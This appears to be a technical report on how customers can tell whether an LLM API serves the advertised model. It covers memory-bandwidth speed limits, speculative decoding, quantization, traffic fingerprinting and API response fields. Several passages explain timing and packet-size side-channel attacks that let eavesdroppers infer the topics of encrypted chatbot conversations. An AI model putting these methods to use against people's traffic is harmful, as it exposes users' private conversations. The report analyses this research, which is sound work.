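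A dense model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, the weights take up 140 GB. NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the faster version of its H100 data-centre processor. At that rate, reading the weights takes about 42 milliseconds (140 ÷ 3,350 seconds), which limits the stream to 24 tokens per second. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights shrink to 35 GB and the minimum time falls to about 10 milliseconds, which raises the limit to 96 tokens per second. The 16-bit case is hypothetical, because an H100 has only 80 GB of memory and could not hold the model.

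With 16-bit weights, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights only when the batch reaches about 300 requests. The formula therefore predicts that a stream runs at the same speed whether the chip is serving one request or almost 300. Real services slow down at smaller batch sizes because the chip must also read a separate key-value cache for each conversation, which this version of the formula leaves out.

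### Spreading the model over many chips

Providers usually split a large model over several chips, so that each reads only part of the weights. The chips then have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, an operation called a reduction, and they wait while the messages travel. Erdil adds this delay to the formula:

token latency = 2Lrh(√G − 1) + pN ÷ (GB)

L is the number of layers, r the number of reductions per layer, h the time a message takes to get from one chip to the next, and G the number of chips. The square root appears because the most efficient way to divide a weight matrix is to cut it both lengthwise and crosswise, in which case each reduction involves only about √G chips. Adding chips shortens the reading and lengthens the communication, so beyond a certain number, more chips make the model slower. The minimum latency at that number is

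3(Lrh)^(2/3) × (pN ÷ B)^(1/3) − 2Lrh

For the 16-bit 70-billion-parameter model, with 80 layers, four reductions per layer and 1 microsecond per hop, the calculated speed is highest with 26 chips. Each token then takes about 2.6 ms for communication and 1.6 ms for reading weights, or 4.2 ms in total, which gives 236 tokens per second. Erdil gets 234 using a slightly lower bandwidth. The fastest service for Llama 3 70B on NVIDIA hardware ran at about 150 tokens per second, according to April 2024 data that Erdil took from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

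This limit is less firm than the one for a single chip, because better software and networks can shorten communication time. Erdil's fuller analysis, which includes the fixed time needed to start each calculation and each reduction, gives a maximum of 152 tokens per second for the same language model, even with 8-bit weights. Under this analysis, no provider could have achieved the leading provider's combination of speed and price by producing one token per reading of the weights. Erdil infers that the provider was using speculative decoding or something similar, but adds that it may have had faster communication software than the analysis allowed for.

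### Testing the limit on an A40

*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies how a local system can decide when to answer a question and when to pass it to a person. It includes timings of several small models, run on a single A40 processor with 16-bit weights and one request at a time. The A40 has 48 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 696 GB per second, according to its datasheet (NVIDIA, 2022). The minimum times in the table follow from that bandwidth and the parameter counts in the models' names.

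| Model | Weights at 16 bits | Minimum time per token | Measured time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 4 GB | 5.7 ms | 7.9 ms |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 8 GB | 11.5 ms | 17.1 ms |
| Cogito v1 8B | 16 GB | 23.0 ms | 28.0 ms |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 18 GB | 25.9 ms | 30.5 ms |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 54 GB | 77.6 ms | 49.6 ms |

The first four models took between 18% and 49% longer than the minimum, about what one would expect from a real system. The 27B model took 36% less than the minimum. If it is a dense model, as its name suggests, the description of the experiment must be wrong or incomplete. Its weights would also not fit in the card's memory at 16 bits.

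Storing the weights at 8 bits or using two A40s would halve the minimum to 38.8 ms and let the model fit. Speculative decoding could explain the speed but not how the weights fit. Alkiek and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy, and the most likely cause seems to be an unreported setting for the largest model. The timing cannot identify that setting, but it shows that at least one of the model, the precision and the hardware differed from what was stated.

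### Why only high speed is informative

An API customer can apply the same test in principle, but usually doesn't know the type of chip, the number of chips or the numerical precision. Each unknown increases the maximum size of the model that could have produced the stream. The next table gives that maximum for a dense model that produces 100 tokens per second and reads its weights once per token.

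| Hardware | 16-bit weights | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 17 billion | 34 billion | 67 billion |
| Eight H100s | 134 billion | 268 billion | 536 billion |

The second row is generous because it ignores communication. Newer hardware raises the limit much further. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculate that eight NVIDIA B200 processors, with a combined bandwidth of 64 TB per second, could in theory produce 3,047 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5. This large open model reads about 21 GB of weights per token at 4 bits. SemiAnalysis add that GPUs, such as the B200 and H100, are poorly suited to very fast responses to a single user, so the calculated limit is not a forecast of actual speed. A customer can therefore seldom catch a substitution with the bandwidth limit alone, unless the provider has committed to particular hardware and precision.

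A slow stream is even weaker evidence of size. In *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025) timed open models on a single A100, one request at a time, and found that latency varied by a factor of up to 3.5 between models of the same size. MiniCPM-1B was slower than Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 times as many parameters. Latency rose in proportion to the number of layers, because the chip has to finish one layer before it starts the next, but making small models wider had almost no effect. A deep, narrow model can therefore be slower than a much larger one that is shallow and wide.

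Long conversations also slow the stream. Erdil calculates this effect for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters and 244 GB of weights at 16 bits. Each token of context adds about 360 kilobytes to the key-value cache, so at 100,000 tokens the chips read 36 GB of cache for every token they generate. Once a batch contains more than about seven such conversations, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights. Speed comparisons between two services are therefore more informative about model size when the contexts are short and equal in length, but even then the slower service may be busier, or its provider may be slowing it deliberately.

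### Quantization

Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and some arithmetic but can make the answers worse. Its effect on speed is harder for a customer to see when many chips share the model. On one chip, halving the precision halves the minimum time per token. With many chips, most of the delay is communication, and Erdil's formula predicts that halving the precision raises the maximum speed by only about 26%.

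A provider is also more likely to use the saving to cut costs. Erdil calculated the most attractive way to serve Llama 3 70B at each precision, given one assumption about how much customers will pay for speed. With 16-bit weights, the model ran at 83 tokens per second on 13 chips and cost $0.70 per million tokens. With 4-bit weights, it ran at 122 tokens per second on four chips and cost $0.23. The cost fell by two-thirds while the speed rose by less than half. A provider that wanted to hide the change could give up the extra speed by running larger batches.

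### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its parameters, called the active parameters, to process any one token. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of personal technical notes, gives about 37 billion active parameters for DeepSeek-V3 out of roughly 700 billion. In Erdil's fuller model, with 8-bit weights and speculative decoding, DeepSeek-V3 has a higher maximum speed (215 tokens per second) than the dense Llama 3 70B (189), even though it has ten times as many parameters.

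The amount of memory the chips read also depends on how many other customers they are serving, since different tokens need different experts. If a model uses one expert in s, and the b requests in a batch choose theirs independently and evenly, the average share of experts that the chips have to read is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

With one expert in 32 active, a single request reads about 3% of the experts, a batch of 32 reads 64%, and a batch of 100 reads 96%. *Entries for July 14, 2026* states that the chips must read all the parameters for every token however small the batch, but by Erdil's formula this is roughly true only for large batches. The active parameters are the safer figure to use in a test because the service must have read at least those. The customer could not tell from the speed whether the model had many more experts.

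### Speculative decoding, step by step

Speculative decoding is the hardest complication to account for when estimating a model's size from its generation speed. A draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, so the main model's weights no longer have to be read separately for each token.

The draft model generates a fixed number of tokens, γ, and records the probability q that it gave to each. The main model then processes all γ tokens in a single pass, much as it processes a prompt, and calculates its own probability p for each one. The software goes through the tokens in order and accepts each with probability min(1, p/q). It always accepts a token if the main model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. If the draft model gave a token 0.8 and the main model gives it 0.4, the software accepts it half the time.

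At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything after it. It then draws a replacement from the tokens to which the main model assigns a higher probability than the draft model does, in proportion to the difference, and the next round begins. The output has exactly the same probabilities as if the main model had written every token itself. The text therefore doesn't show whether a provider used this method, and a provider that uses it is still serving the advertised model.

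If every token has the same chance α of passing, the average number of tokens per round is

V = (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

and the average time per token is (t_P + γt_Q) ÷ V, where t_P is the time for one pass of the main model and t_Q the time the draft model takes per token. Suppose the main model needs 40 ms per pass and the draft model 4 ms per token, and the draft model writes five tokens at a time. Each round takes 60 ms. With an acceptance rate of 0.9, it yields 4.1 tokens on average and the stream runs at 68 tokens per second. At 0.7 the speed is 46 tokens per second, and at 0.5 it is 32. Without the draft model, it would be 25.

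The acceptance rate depends on how closely the two models agree. They usually agree more on predictable text, because even a small model gets an obvious next word right. Erdil used the log-probabilities that some APIs return to estimate acceptance rates for pairs of Llama models. The estimates ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, depending on the prompts and the pair. Two customers of the same service could therefore see quite different speeds only because one asks for standard computer code and the other for unusual prose.

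With speculative decoding, the minimum time in the bandwidth test applies to each round rather than each token, and the customer does not know how many tokens a round produced. Choosing prompts on which the draft model is likely to fail brings the speed closer to one token per reading of the model's weights, but can't guarantee that rate.

### Signs of speculative decoding in GPT-4 and Claude

An outsider can also use the link between speed and predictability to detect speculative decoding. Quantization and faster chips speed up all text about equally, so a service that generates predictable text much faster than unpredictable text must be using a technique whose speedup depends on the content, such as speculative decoding.

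Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, compared the speed of three releases of OpenAI's GPT-4 on easy and hard requests. The easy requests included counting from 1 to 100, and the hard ones included writing a program to check whether a number is prime. They timed the first 100 tokens of each reply. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. The preview of GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023 and January 2024, was about 10% faster on the easy requests than on the hard ones, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on the easy ones. Carlini and Nasr concluded that OpenAI had introduced techniques whose speed depends on the text, but did not try to identify them. Sending easy requests to a smaller model would also have produced a difference in average speed, so the comparison alone does not show whether one model wrote all the replies.

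Carlini and Nasr mainly wanted to find out what an eavesdropper could learn from the timing of encrypted packets. For GPT-3.5, they recorded 250 replies to a request for the first 50 numbers and 250 to a request for 50 random numbers. They then fitted a statistical model to the gaps between packets, and on 500 new replies it identified the request correctly 94.7% of the time. The two kinds of reply had similar timing until about the 50th token, when the sequential numbers began to show a pause followed by two very fast tokens. A method that produces tokens in groups would explain this mid-reply change better than a choice of model made at the start.

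The same attack on Claude 3 Opus was only 60% accurate at first, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so Carlini and Nasr could work out how many tokens a packet held from its length. After they corrected the timings for this, accuracy rose to 100%.

These tests were easy because they only required choosing between two known requests. On the ChatGPT website, a neural network that used packet times and sizes could tell medical from programming questions 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. Identifying which of ten languages a reply was in succeeded about half the time. Carlini and Nasr also ran open models themselves with five different acceleration methods. On those models, accuracy at telling medical from programming conversations reached between 89.5% and 99.8% after several exchanges.

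The measurements describe services from 2023 and 2024, and some went out of date during the study. Carlini and Nasr trained their attack on one day and repeated it over the following month. It kept working on two Claude 3 models, lost accuracy slowly on GPT-4 Turbo, and dropped suddenly to chance on GPT-3.5 at the end of the month. They suspected that OpenAI had changed how it served GPT-3.5. A customer watching for model substitution would have seen the same sudden change, but could not have told from timing alone whether the model had changed or only the serving software.

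### Faster chips and paid fast modes

Some companies serve models on chips that store the weights in on-chip memory. Groq's chips have a memory bandwidth of up to 80 TB per second, about 24 times that of an H100, but hold only about 0.23 GB each, so an 8-bit model with 70 billion parameters would need about 300 of them just for its weights. Erdil reports that Groq's service was generally two to three times as fast as the fastest provider on NVIDIA hardware. The gain is much smaller than the difference in bandwidth because the chips still have to communicate with each other. Even so, a customer who assumed the model ran on NVIDIA hardware would think it was much smaller than it is.

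Providers can also sell the same model at more than one speed. In a fast mode, the customer pays more per token for a quicker stream, which the provider can deliver by putting fewer requests in each batch or using more chips. *Entries for July 14, 2026* calculates how much speed smaller batches can add from the time needed to read the weights, because shrinking the batch cannot reduce latency below that time. Going faster would require more hardware, fewer bits per weight or speculative decoding. Speed therefore depends partly on price, and a customer who finds one service twice as fast as another has to rule out a difference in batch size before suspecting a difference in model.

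### Estimating the size of secret models

Erdil's formula can also be used to estimate a model's size from its speed. In dense models, the number of layers tends to grow roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters. Under that assumption, the minimum latency grows as the square root of model size. Starting from Llama 3 8B at 400 tokens per second, the rule predicts 135 tokens per second for a model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. Both are close to the speeds that the leading NVIDIA-based providers achieved.

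Because the rule relates speed to the square root of model size, estimating size from speed squares any error in the speed. If better hardware or speculative decoding makes a provider's stream twice as fast as the rule assumes, the estimate will be a quarter of the true size. Even for Llama 3 70B, which fits the rule well, the observed 150 tokens per second would give an estimate of 57 billion parameters.

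Erdil estimated in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, and that both it and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably about a tenth the size of the original GPT-4. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at about 400 billion parameters and explains that the estimates are based on speed and price. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million tokens. With Llama 3 8B as the reference, the square-root rule alone would give a dense model running at those speeds 57 to 128 billion parameters. The gap between that range and 200 billion gives some idea of how much the estimate depends on assumptions about hardware and architecture.

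Price helps in estimating a model's size only if it is close to the cost of running the model. Several companies compete on price to sell access to the same Llama models, and Erdil found that they appeared to charge less than twice what the processors cost to rent. The developer of a closed model has no rival selling the same model, so its margin could be much larger. Price and speed can also reflect the hardware rather than the model's size. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* suggests that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1 were slow and expensive because too few of the Amazon chips they were meant for were available. This is a guess, but such a shortage would make a size estimate based on speed and price too high.

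OpenAI and Anthropic kept the sizes of these models secret, so outsiders could not check Erdil's estimates directly. Open models allow a rough check of the simplest method, which compares an unknown model with a known one on the same service and assumes that time per token is proportional to size. Alkiek and colleagues' timings are close to ideal for this because they were made with one chip, one software package and no other users. With Qwen 3.5 9B as the reference, the method gives 8.3 billion parameters for the 8B Cogito model, 5.1 billion for the 4B Qwen model and 2.3 billion for the 2B model, all within 30% of the actual sizes. It gives 14.6 billion for the 27B model, whose precision or hardware evidently differed from the others'.

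## Identifying a model from the pattern of its streamed output

Average speed is a poor guide to which model is running, but a stream has other measurable properties, such as packet sizes and how the server groups tokens. Traffic fingerprinting combines dozens of these properties and uses machine learning to match a stream to a known model. In laboratory tests, it has identified the correct model from among ten more than 95% of the time. Results are weaker for commercial services, and weaker still when the observer moves to another network.

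### From captured packets to a named model

The method needs only the timing, direction and length of packets, which encryption does not hide. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a study that infers the topics of encrypted conversations, give the relation for the standard protocol that secures web traffic:

encrypted size = original size + C

C is a small constant, so a message that is ten bytes longer before encryption is also ten bytes longer afterwards.

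To build a reference collection, the observer sends many prompts to every candidate model, records only the time, size and direction of each packet, and labels each recording with the model that produced it. Software then calculates a fixed set of numerical features from each recording, such as the median gap between packets or the size of the largest packet. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, finds combinations of features that separate the models. For a new recording, the software calculates the same features and the classifier picks the candidate that fits best.

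Researchers score classifiers by recall, the share of a model's recordings that the classifier attributes to that model, and precision, the share of recordings attributed to a model that actually came from it. They also use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Balanced accuracy is the average recall across all the models. With ten candidates, random guessing gives 10%.

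### Why the streams differ

Different models answer the same prompt with different wording, length and formatting, which affects how much data the server sends and when it stops.

Different models can stream the same text in different pieces because their tokenizers split words differently. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how eavesdroppers can reconstruct conversations, gives the example of "severability", which DeepSeek's tokenizer splits into "sever" and "ability" and OpenAI's splits into "se", "ver" and "ability". If the server sends each token separately, an observer sees pieces of 5 and 7 characters with DeepSeek's tokenizer and of 2, 3 and 7 with OpenAI's.

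Models also differ in the rhythm of their token output. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) ran six small models on the same processor and asked each to repeat an identical text, so their wording would not differ. The models still differed in the average gap between tokens, how much the gaps varied, and when longer pauses occurred.

Finally, the server decides how to cut the stream into messages. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's API usually put one to three tokens in a packet, while OpenAI's put exactly two in 98% of packets. Each message also carries metadata, whose length can be very regular. In DeepSeek's API, the metadata took up about 264 bytes per token, so a packet of 804 bytes held three tokens totaling 12 characters (804 − 3 × 264 = 12).

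The wording and tokenizer come from the model, whichever server runs it. The deployment determines how the stream is split into chunks, and the timing of those chunks depends on both the model and the deployment. A classifier uses any feature that separates its training examples, whether it comes from the model, the deployment or both.

### Open models at increasing distances

Alhazbi and colleagues first tested 16 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. They ran the models on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, using Ollama, a program for running models locally. They then moved the client to another machine on the same local network, and later to Sweden, while the server stayed in Qatar. They encrypted the traffic over the internet but not on the local network.

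On one machine's GPU, the average gap between tokens ranged from 2.9 ms for Llama 3.2 1B to 9.9 ms for Gemma 2 9B. Each model's gaps were consistent, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.1 ms. When the same models ran on the machine's CPU, the gaps were about ten times as long and more variable.

The local network barely changed the average gaps, but it raised the standard deviations to between 5 and 9.4 ms, which for most of the models is about as large as the average gap or larger. Alhazbi and colleagues call this variability low, but it is low only compared with the internet. They trained no classifier for either of these nearby settings, so they report timing distributions there, not accuracy.

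Between Qatar and Sweden, the average gap between packets grew to 57–176 ms, with standard deviations of 100–306 ms. Alhazbi and colleagues attribute this to network conditions such as latency, but a constant delay doesn't change the gaps, and random delays lengthen some and shorten others. The more likely explanation is that the connection combined many tokens into each packet, since the average gap grew by a similar factor (13 to 21) for every model. The averages also stayed in nearly the same order, with Llama 3.2 1B still the fastest and Gemma 2 9B still the slowest.

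A neural network trained on the raw packet times and sizes from this remote test memorised its training data and did poorly on new recordings. Alhazbi and colleagues therefore calculated 36 features over half-second windows, starting a new window every tenth of a second. The features included packet rates, percentiles of the gaps between packets, measures of regularity, and the correlation between packet size and timing. The network then classified sequences of 128 windows, which cover about 13 seconds of traffic.

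With these features, most of the 16 models had F1 scores above 0.85 on newly collected data. The Phi models scored only about 0.6 to 0.7, and the classifier tended to confuse Phi-3 with Phi-3.5. These are successive versions of a model with the same number of parameters (3.8 billion) and almost the same speed. This method is therefore bad at detecting when a provider quietly replaces one version with the next.

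### Ten proprietary models on their chat pages

Alhazbi and colleagues then studied ten proprietary models through the companies' chat websites rather than their APIs. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI; Haiku, Sonnet 3.5 and Opus from Anthropic; and Mistral Small, Large 2, Nemo and Pixtral Large from Mistral. They trained the classifier on about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model and tested it under three changed conditions.

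| Models | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 open | Same machine | Average gaps of 2.9–9.9 ms; no classifier |
| 16 open | Local network, unencrypted | Average gaps of 3.2–10.3 ms; no classifier |
| 16 open | Internet, Qatar to Sweden | F1 above 0.85 for most models, about 0.6–0.7 for Phi |
| 10 proprietary | Different day | Average F1 of 85% |
| 10 proprietary | Trained in Qatar, tested in Sweden | Average F1 of 74% |
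| 10 proprietary | Through a VPN server in Germany | Average F1 of 71% |

Changing the network lowered the score by 11 percentage points compared with the different-day test, and using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through an extra server, lowered it by 14. The scores were still far above chance, so something in the pattern survives a change of route. GPT-4o mini's score fell most when the network changed, while Mistral Small and Mistral Nemo held up well in both tests. Each test used only 1,000 seconds of new traffic, or about 75 separate stretches of 13 seconds, so small differences between the scores mean little.

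When the classifier was wrong, it usually chose another model from the same company. It confused GPT-4o with GPT-4, and in the VPN test it also confused GPT-4o mini with GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2 with Mistral Nemo. These mistakes matter more than the averages because a developer that wanted to save money would most likely substitute one of its own cheaper models, and the method did worst in those cases.

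Distinguishing companies may also have been easier than distinguishing models. Each company's website has its own message format and servers, and the 36 features include packet sizes. A classifier could learn to recognise the website and then have only three or four models to choose from.

The study was motivated by a different kind of fraud, in which a reseller claims to have its own advanced model but secretly forwards every request to a company such as OpenAI. Alhazbi and colleagues assumed that the reseller would not alter the timing, because doing so would make the service worse, but they did not test such a service. A reseller can also change the timing unintentionally. Zhang and colleagues found that chat applications built on another company's API often resend the text one token at a time, even when the API delivered it in groups.

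### Sixty thousand replies from one server

The largest test so far is by Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open models, producing 60,000 recordings. The prompts covered summarization, programming, mathematics, logic, technical explanations and adversarial requests. They ran all the models themselves on a server with two H100 processors, although the paper's full title refers to cloud services.

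They calculated 168 features per recording and used a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees each vote for a model. They put all the recordings of a given prompt into either training or testing, so the classifier could not identify a model by matching its response to an earlier one to the same prompt. Its balanced accuracy was 97.7%, and 95.7% in a second analysis with only one recording for each combination of model and prompt.

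In the second analysis, Pouryousef and colleagues tested which features mattered by training the classifier on each family of features alone, then on all the other families.

| Feature family | Number of features | Accuracy with this family alone | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 75 | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet size | 21 | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 28 | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 22 | 48.0% | 95.8% |
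| Rate | 12 | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Volume and direction | 10 | 30.2% | 96.3% |

A burst is an unbroken run of data-carrying packets travelling in one direction. The burst features describe the number, size, duration and spacing of bursts. On their own, they did almost as well as all 168 features together, partly because they combine information about size and timing. They were also the only family of features whose removal clearly reduced accuracy.

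Alhazbi and colleagues identified the model two-thirds of the time from timing alone. Differences in model size may not explain most of the variation in the median gap between messages, which ranged from about 19 to 52 ms. An H100 can read the 16-bit weights of a 14-billion-parameter model in about 8 ms. Much of the remaining time probably came from the serving software, which may also have put several tokens in some messages.

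### How much information the burst sizes carry

Pouryousef and colleagues also estimated how much the features reveal without relying on one particular classifier. They measured this as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the model. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Before seeing any traffic, an observer with ten equally likely candidates has

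log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits

of uncertainty. The sizes in bytes of the bursts sent by the server supplied 3.02 bits, which leaves 0.30. The gaps between the server's packets supplied 1.68.

A result called Fano's inequality converts the remaining uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If e is the error rate of the best possible classifier for ten candidates, then

remaining uncertainty ≤ h(e) + e log₂ 9

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). With 0.30 bits left, e must be at least about 3%, so no classifier could exceed about 97% using burst sizes alone. The random forest reached 86.9% with them. Pouryousef and colleagues explain the gap by the looseness of the limit and by errors in estimating information from a finite sample. Their estimate also treats the remaining features as independent once the model is known. If some of them overlap, it counts the same information twice and comes out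 too high.

The most revealing detail is the size of the smallest burst that the server sent in each recording. For each model, at least the middle half of the recordings had exactly the same value, and there were eight such values across the ten models. If the size never varied for a given model, a classifier that used only this size would be right 80% of the time, because it could assign one model to each of the eight sizes. The size would then supply roughly 2.9 bits of information about which model was being served.

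A burst size that stays the same across prompts is unlikely to come from the text of the answer. By the definition above, an answer that streams without interruption is a single burst, so the smallest burst is probably a short message separate from the answer. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that it reflects differences in streaming, a closing message or metadata.

One possible source of the signal is the model's name, which many streaming formats include in every message, so a longer name makes a longer message. The ten model names that Pouryousef and colleagues list have eight different lengths. Three are 20 characters long, including Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning and LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B, the pair that the classifier confused most often. This may be a coincidence, and the server may have used other names internally. Pouryousef and colleagues have published their data and code, so others could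 check by renaming the models and repeating the experiment.

The answer matters for detecting substitution because a provider that served a cheaper model under the advertised name would normally keep sending that name, and a fingerprint based on the name's length would not change. Metadata cannot fully explain the results, since timing features also did far better than chance and accuracy fell when the researchers changed the prompts. But the 94.2% for burst features does not reliably measure how distinctively the models themselves behave.

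### A fingerprint of the model or of the deployment

The fingerprint does not seem to come from the model's architecture. Two of the ten models, Qwen3-14B-Base and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B, have the same architecture, and the second is a version of the first with further training in scientific reasoning. The classifier correctly identified every recording of the base model and 96.7% of those of the other. It most often confused a Phi model with a Llama model that has a different architecture and about twice as many parameters.

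Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that the method identifies the deployed system (the combination of model, training, tokenizer and serving software). Their results support their conclusion that architecture alone does not explain the fingerprint. The results do not show how much the serving software contributes, because all ten models ran on the same server and used the same streaming method.

To separate a model's fingerprint from that of its deployment, researchers would have to run several models on several deployments, train a classifier on some of the deployments and test it on the others. If the classifier still recognised the models, it would have learned a fingerprint of the model rather than the deployment. Neither study did this. Alhazbi and colleagues came closest by comparing the graphics card with the ordinary processor, but they did not use the comparison to test a classifier.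 They accept that the fingerprint depends on the hardware and suggest recalibrating it whenever the hardware changes.

An outside customer seldom knows when a deployment has changed. Such a change can stop a trained classifier from working, as happened when Carlini and Nasr's timing attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly failed after a month. The same model can also have several fingerprints at the same time, even with one provider. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's chat page sent each token in its own packet, with the packets arriving in quick groups, while its API combined each group into one packet.

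This limits what a customer can use as a reference. A customer who has recorded an open model on the developer's own API would expect a reseller's version to differ from that recording even if the reseller were honest, because the reseller uses different hardware and software. Earlier recordings of the reseller's own service are a better reference, but they can only show that something has changed since they were made. If the reseller substituted the model from the beginning, the customer would have recorded the substitute.

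### New prompts, settings and candidates

Pouryousef and colleagues also changed the prompts and the temperature. In this experiment, the classifier's accuracy was 93.2% before these changes. Adding instructions before and after each prompt, without changing the task, reduced it to 69.5%. Changing the temperature reduced it from 93.2% to 75.0% at 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5.

These losses are a bigger problem for an eavesdropper than for a customer, who can send the same prompts at the same temperature every time. But a provider may add hidden instructions to each prompt or change its default settings, and the traffic pattern could then change as much as it did in this experiment even though the model stayed the same.

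Adding more candidates had a smaller effect. Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five models to 92.2% with twenty, while the accuracy expected from random guessing fell from 20% to 5%. But the error rate grew about fivefold, and commercial marketplaces offer far more than twenty models. Using a simpler set of 35 features, based on overall timing and packet sizes, reduced accuracy from 76.0% to 48.8%.

All of these are closed-world tests, in which the right answer is always one of the candidates. In practice, a provider might serve a model that the observer has never recorded, or a compressed version of the advertised one. A classifier that must choose from its list will identify the substitute as the advertised model if that is the closest match. Neither study included a "none of these" option or treated compressed versions of a model as separate candidates. High accuracy in such a test also doesn't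 show how often a customer using the method would wrongly accuse an honest provider.

### From the laboratory to commercial services

Pouryousef and colleagues used models with only about 3 to 15 billion parameters. They captured the traffic at the client's network connection, in a setup where lost packets were rare, and they describe no competing load from other users. Alhazbi and colleagues expected larger models to have more distinctive patterns because they need more computation. That may be true, but batching and speculative decoding make the timing of commercial services more variable.

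For commercial services, the evidence comes mainly from the ten models that Alhazbi and colleagues accessed through chat websites, and some of those websites have since changed. Zhang and colleagues report that by late 2025 the chat pages for GPT, Claude and Gemini grouped tokens and padded the packets to several thousand bytes, which removes much of the information about size. The APIs did not pad their packets in the same way. McDonald and Bar Or recorded streams from 28 commercial models and found that most revealed the topic of a conversation, but they did not try to identify the models. Neither fingerprinting study tested a commercial API or replaced one model with another under the same name.

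Methods that use the text of the replies get much stronger results on live services. *DistDNA* (2026) compares the distribution of a service's answers to 20 prompts with stored examples, and it matched 208 of 212 sets of answers to the correct API service out of 106. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) uses one-word answers to everyday questions such as "Name a sound". Forty answers identified the exact model from a group of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Parikh then checked 96 endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter, and 92 matched their advertised models.

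Another text-based method tests whether a service is running the advertised model, which is closer to what a customer wants to know than which of several candidates it most resembles. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) tested this method using single-token answers from 165 models. At the threshold where the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions were equal, both were 7.3%.

A customer who can read the replies has little reason to rely on packet patterns alone. Traffic fingerprinting is more useful to someone who sees only the encrypted stream, such as a network operator. It also works on ordinary traffic, so a provider cannot evade it by recognising test questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

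## What model names, token counts and other response fields reveal

With each reply, a customer also receives a model name, token counts and the reason the answer stopped. Some providers add log-probabilities. The provider could easily falsify most of this, but a false token count can be inconsistent with the visible text or the response time, and software sometimes leaves a revealing name in a field the provider overlooked.

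### The fields and who writes them

An API reply has headers (short labelled lines) and a body, which holds the answer and the usage record. The table draws on OpenAI's *API Overview*, an example response that OpenAI publishes, and *chat_completion*, which documents an older version of OpenAI's Python library.

| Field | Meaning | Likely writer | What a customer can check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
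| Model name | Model used for the reply | API front end or reseller | Nothing else in the record |
| Configuration fingerprint | Backend configuration the model runs with | Serving system | Earlier values only |
| Processing time | Time taken to process the request | API front end | The customer's own timing, which should be longer |
| Prompt and output tokens | Length of prompt and answer | Tokenizer and billing software | A recount of the visible text |
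| Cached tokens | Part of the prompt reused from the cache | Cache software | A shorter wait for the first token |
| Reasoning tokens | Hidden text the model wrote before answering | Billing software | Elapsed time, roughly |
| Stop reason | Why the answer ended | Serving software or reseller | The end of the visible text |
| Error text | Why a server refused the request | Whichever layer refused it | The same request sent by another route |

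A model name can be accurate and still refer to different versions of the model over time. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists undated names such as gpt-5.5 and dated ones such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. A dated name refers to one fixed snapshot, but a provider can switch an undated name to a newer one. OpenAI warns that behaviour can differ between snapshots and recommends the fixed versions to anyone who needs consistency.

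Some response headers reveal little about the model. The `openai-version` header gives the version of the API, currently 2020-10-01, not of the model. OpenAI reserves the right to change the format of its request IDs or the order of the fields without treating this as a breaking change, so an ID in a new format is not evidence of a new model. The processing-time header is more useful, since a customer can subtract it from the total delay to estimate the network's share. In a streamed reply, however, the headers are sent before the text, so the figure cannot include the time taken to generate the whole answer.

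The configuration fingerprint would be a good way to notice changes if providers filled it in reliably. OpenAI's current example response omits it, and the format Cloudflare documents for xAI's Grok models allows it to be empty. In Blackbox AI's *Completions Response Format*, which describes a reseller's replies, the example has "None" in its place.

Blackbox AI's example also contains two stop reasons, one standardised by the reseller and one left as the original provider wrote it. The second could reveal a substitution. For instance, Anthropic's API normally ends an answer with "end_turn" where OpenAI's uses "stop", so "end_turn" in the raw field would be odd for a model sold as OpenAI's. Neither this example nor OpenAI's has a field showing whether another model was substituted. The customer has to compare the model name in the reply with the one in the request, which reveals a fallback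 only if the provider updates the name.

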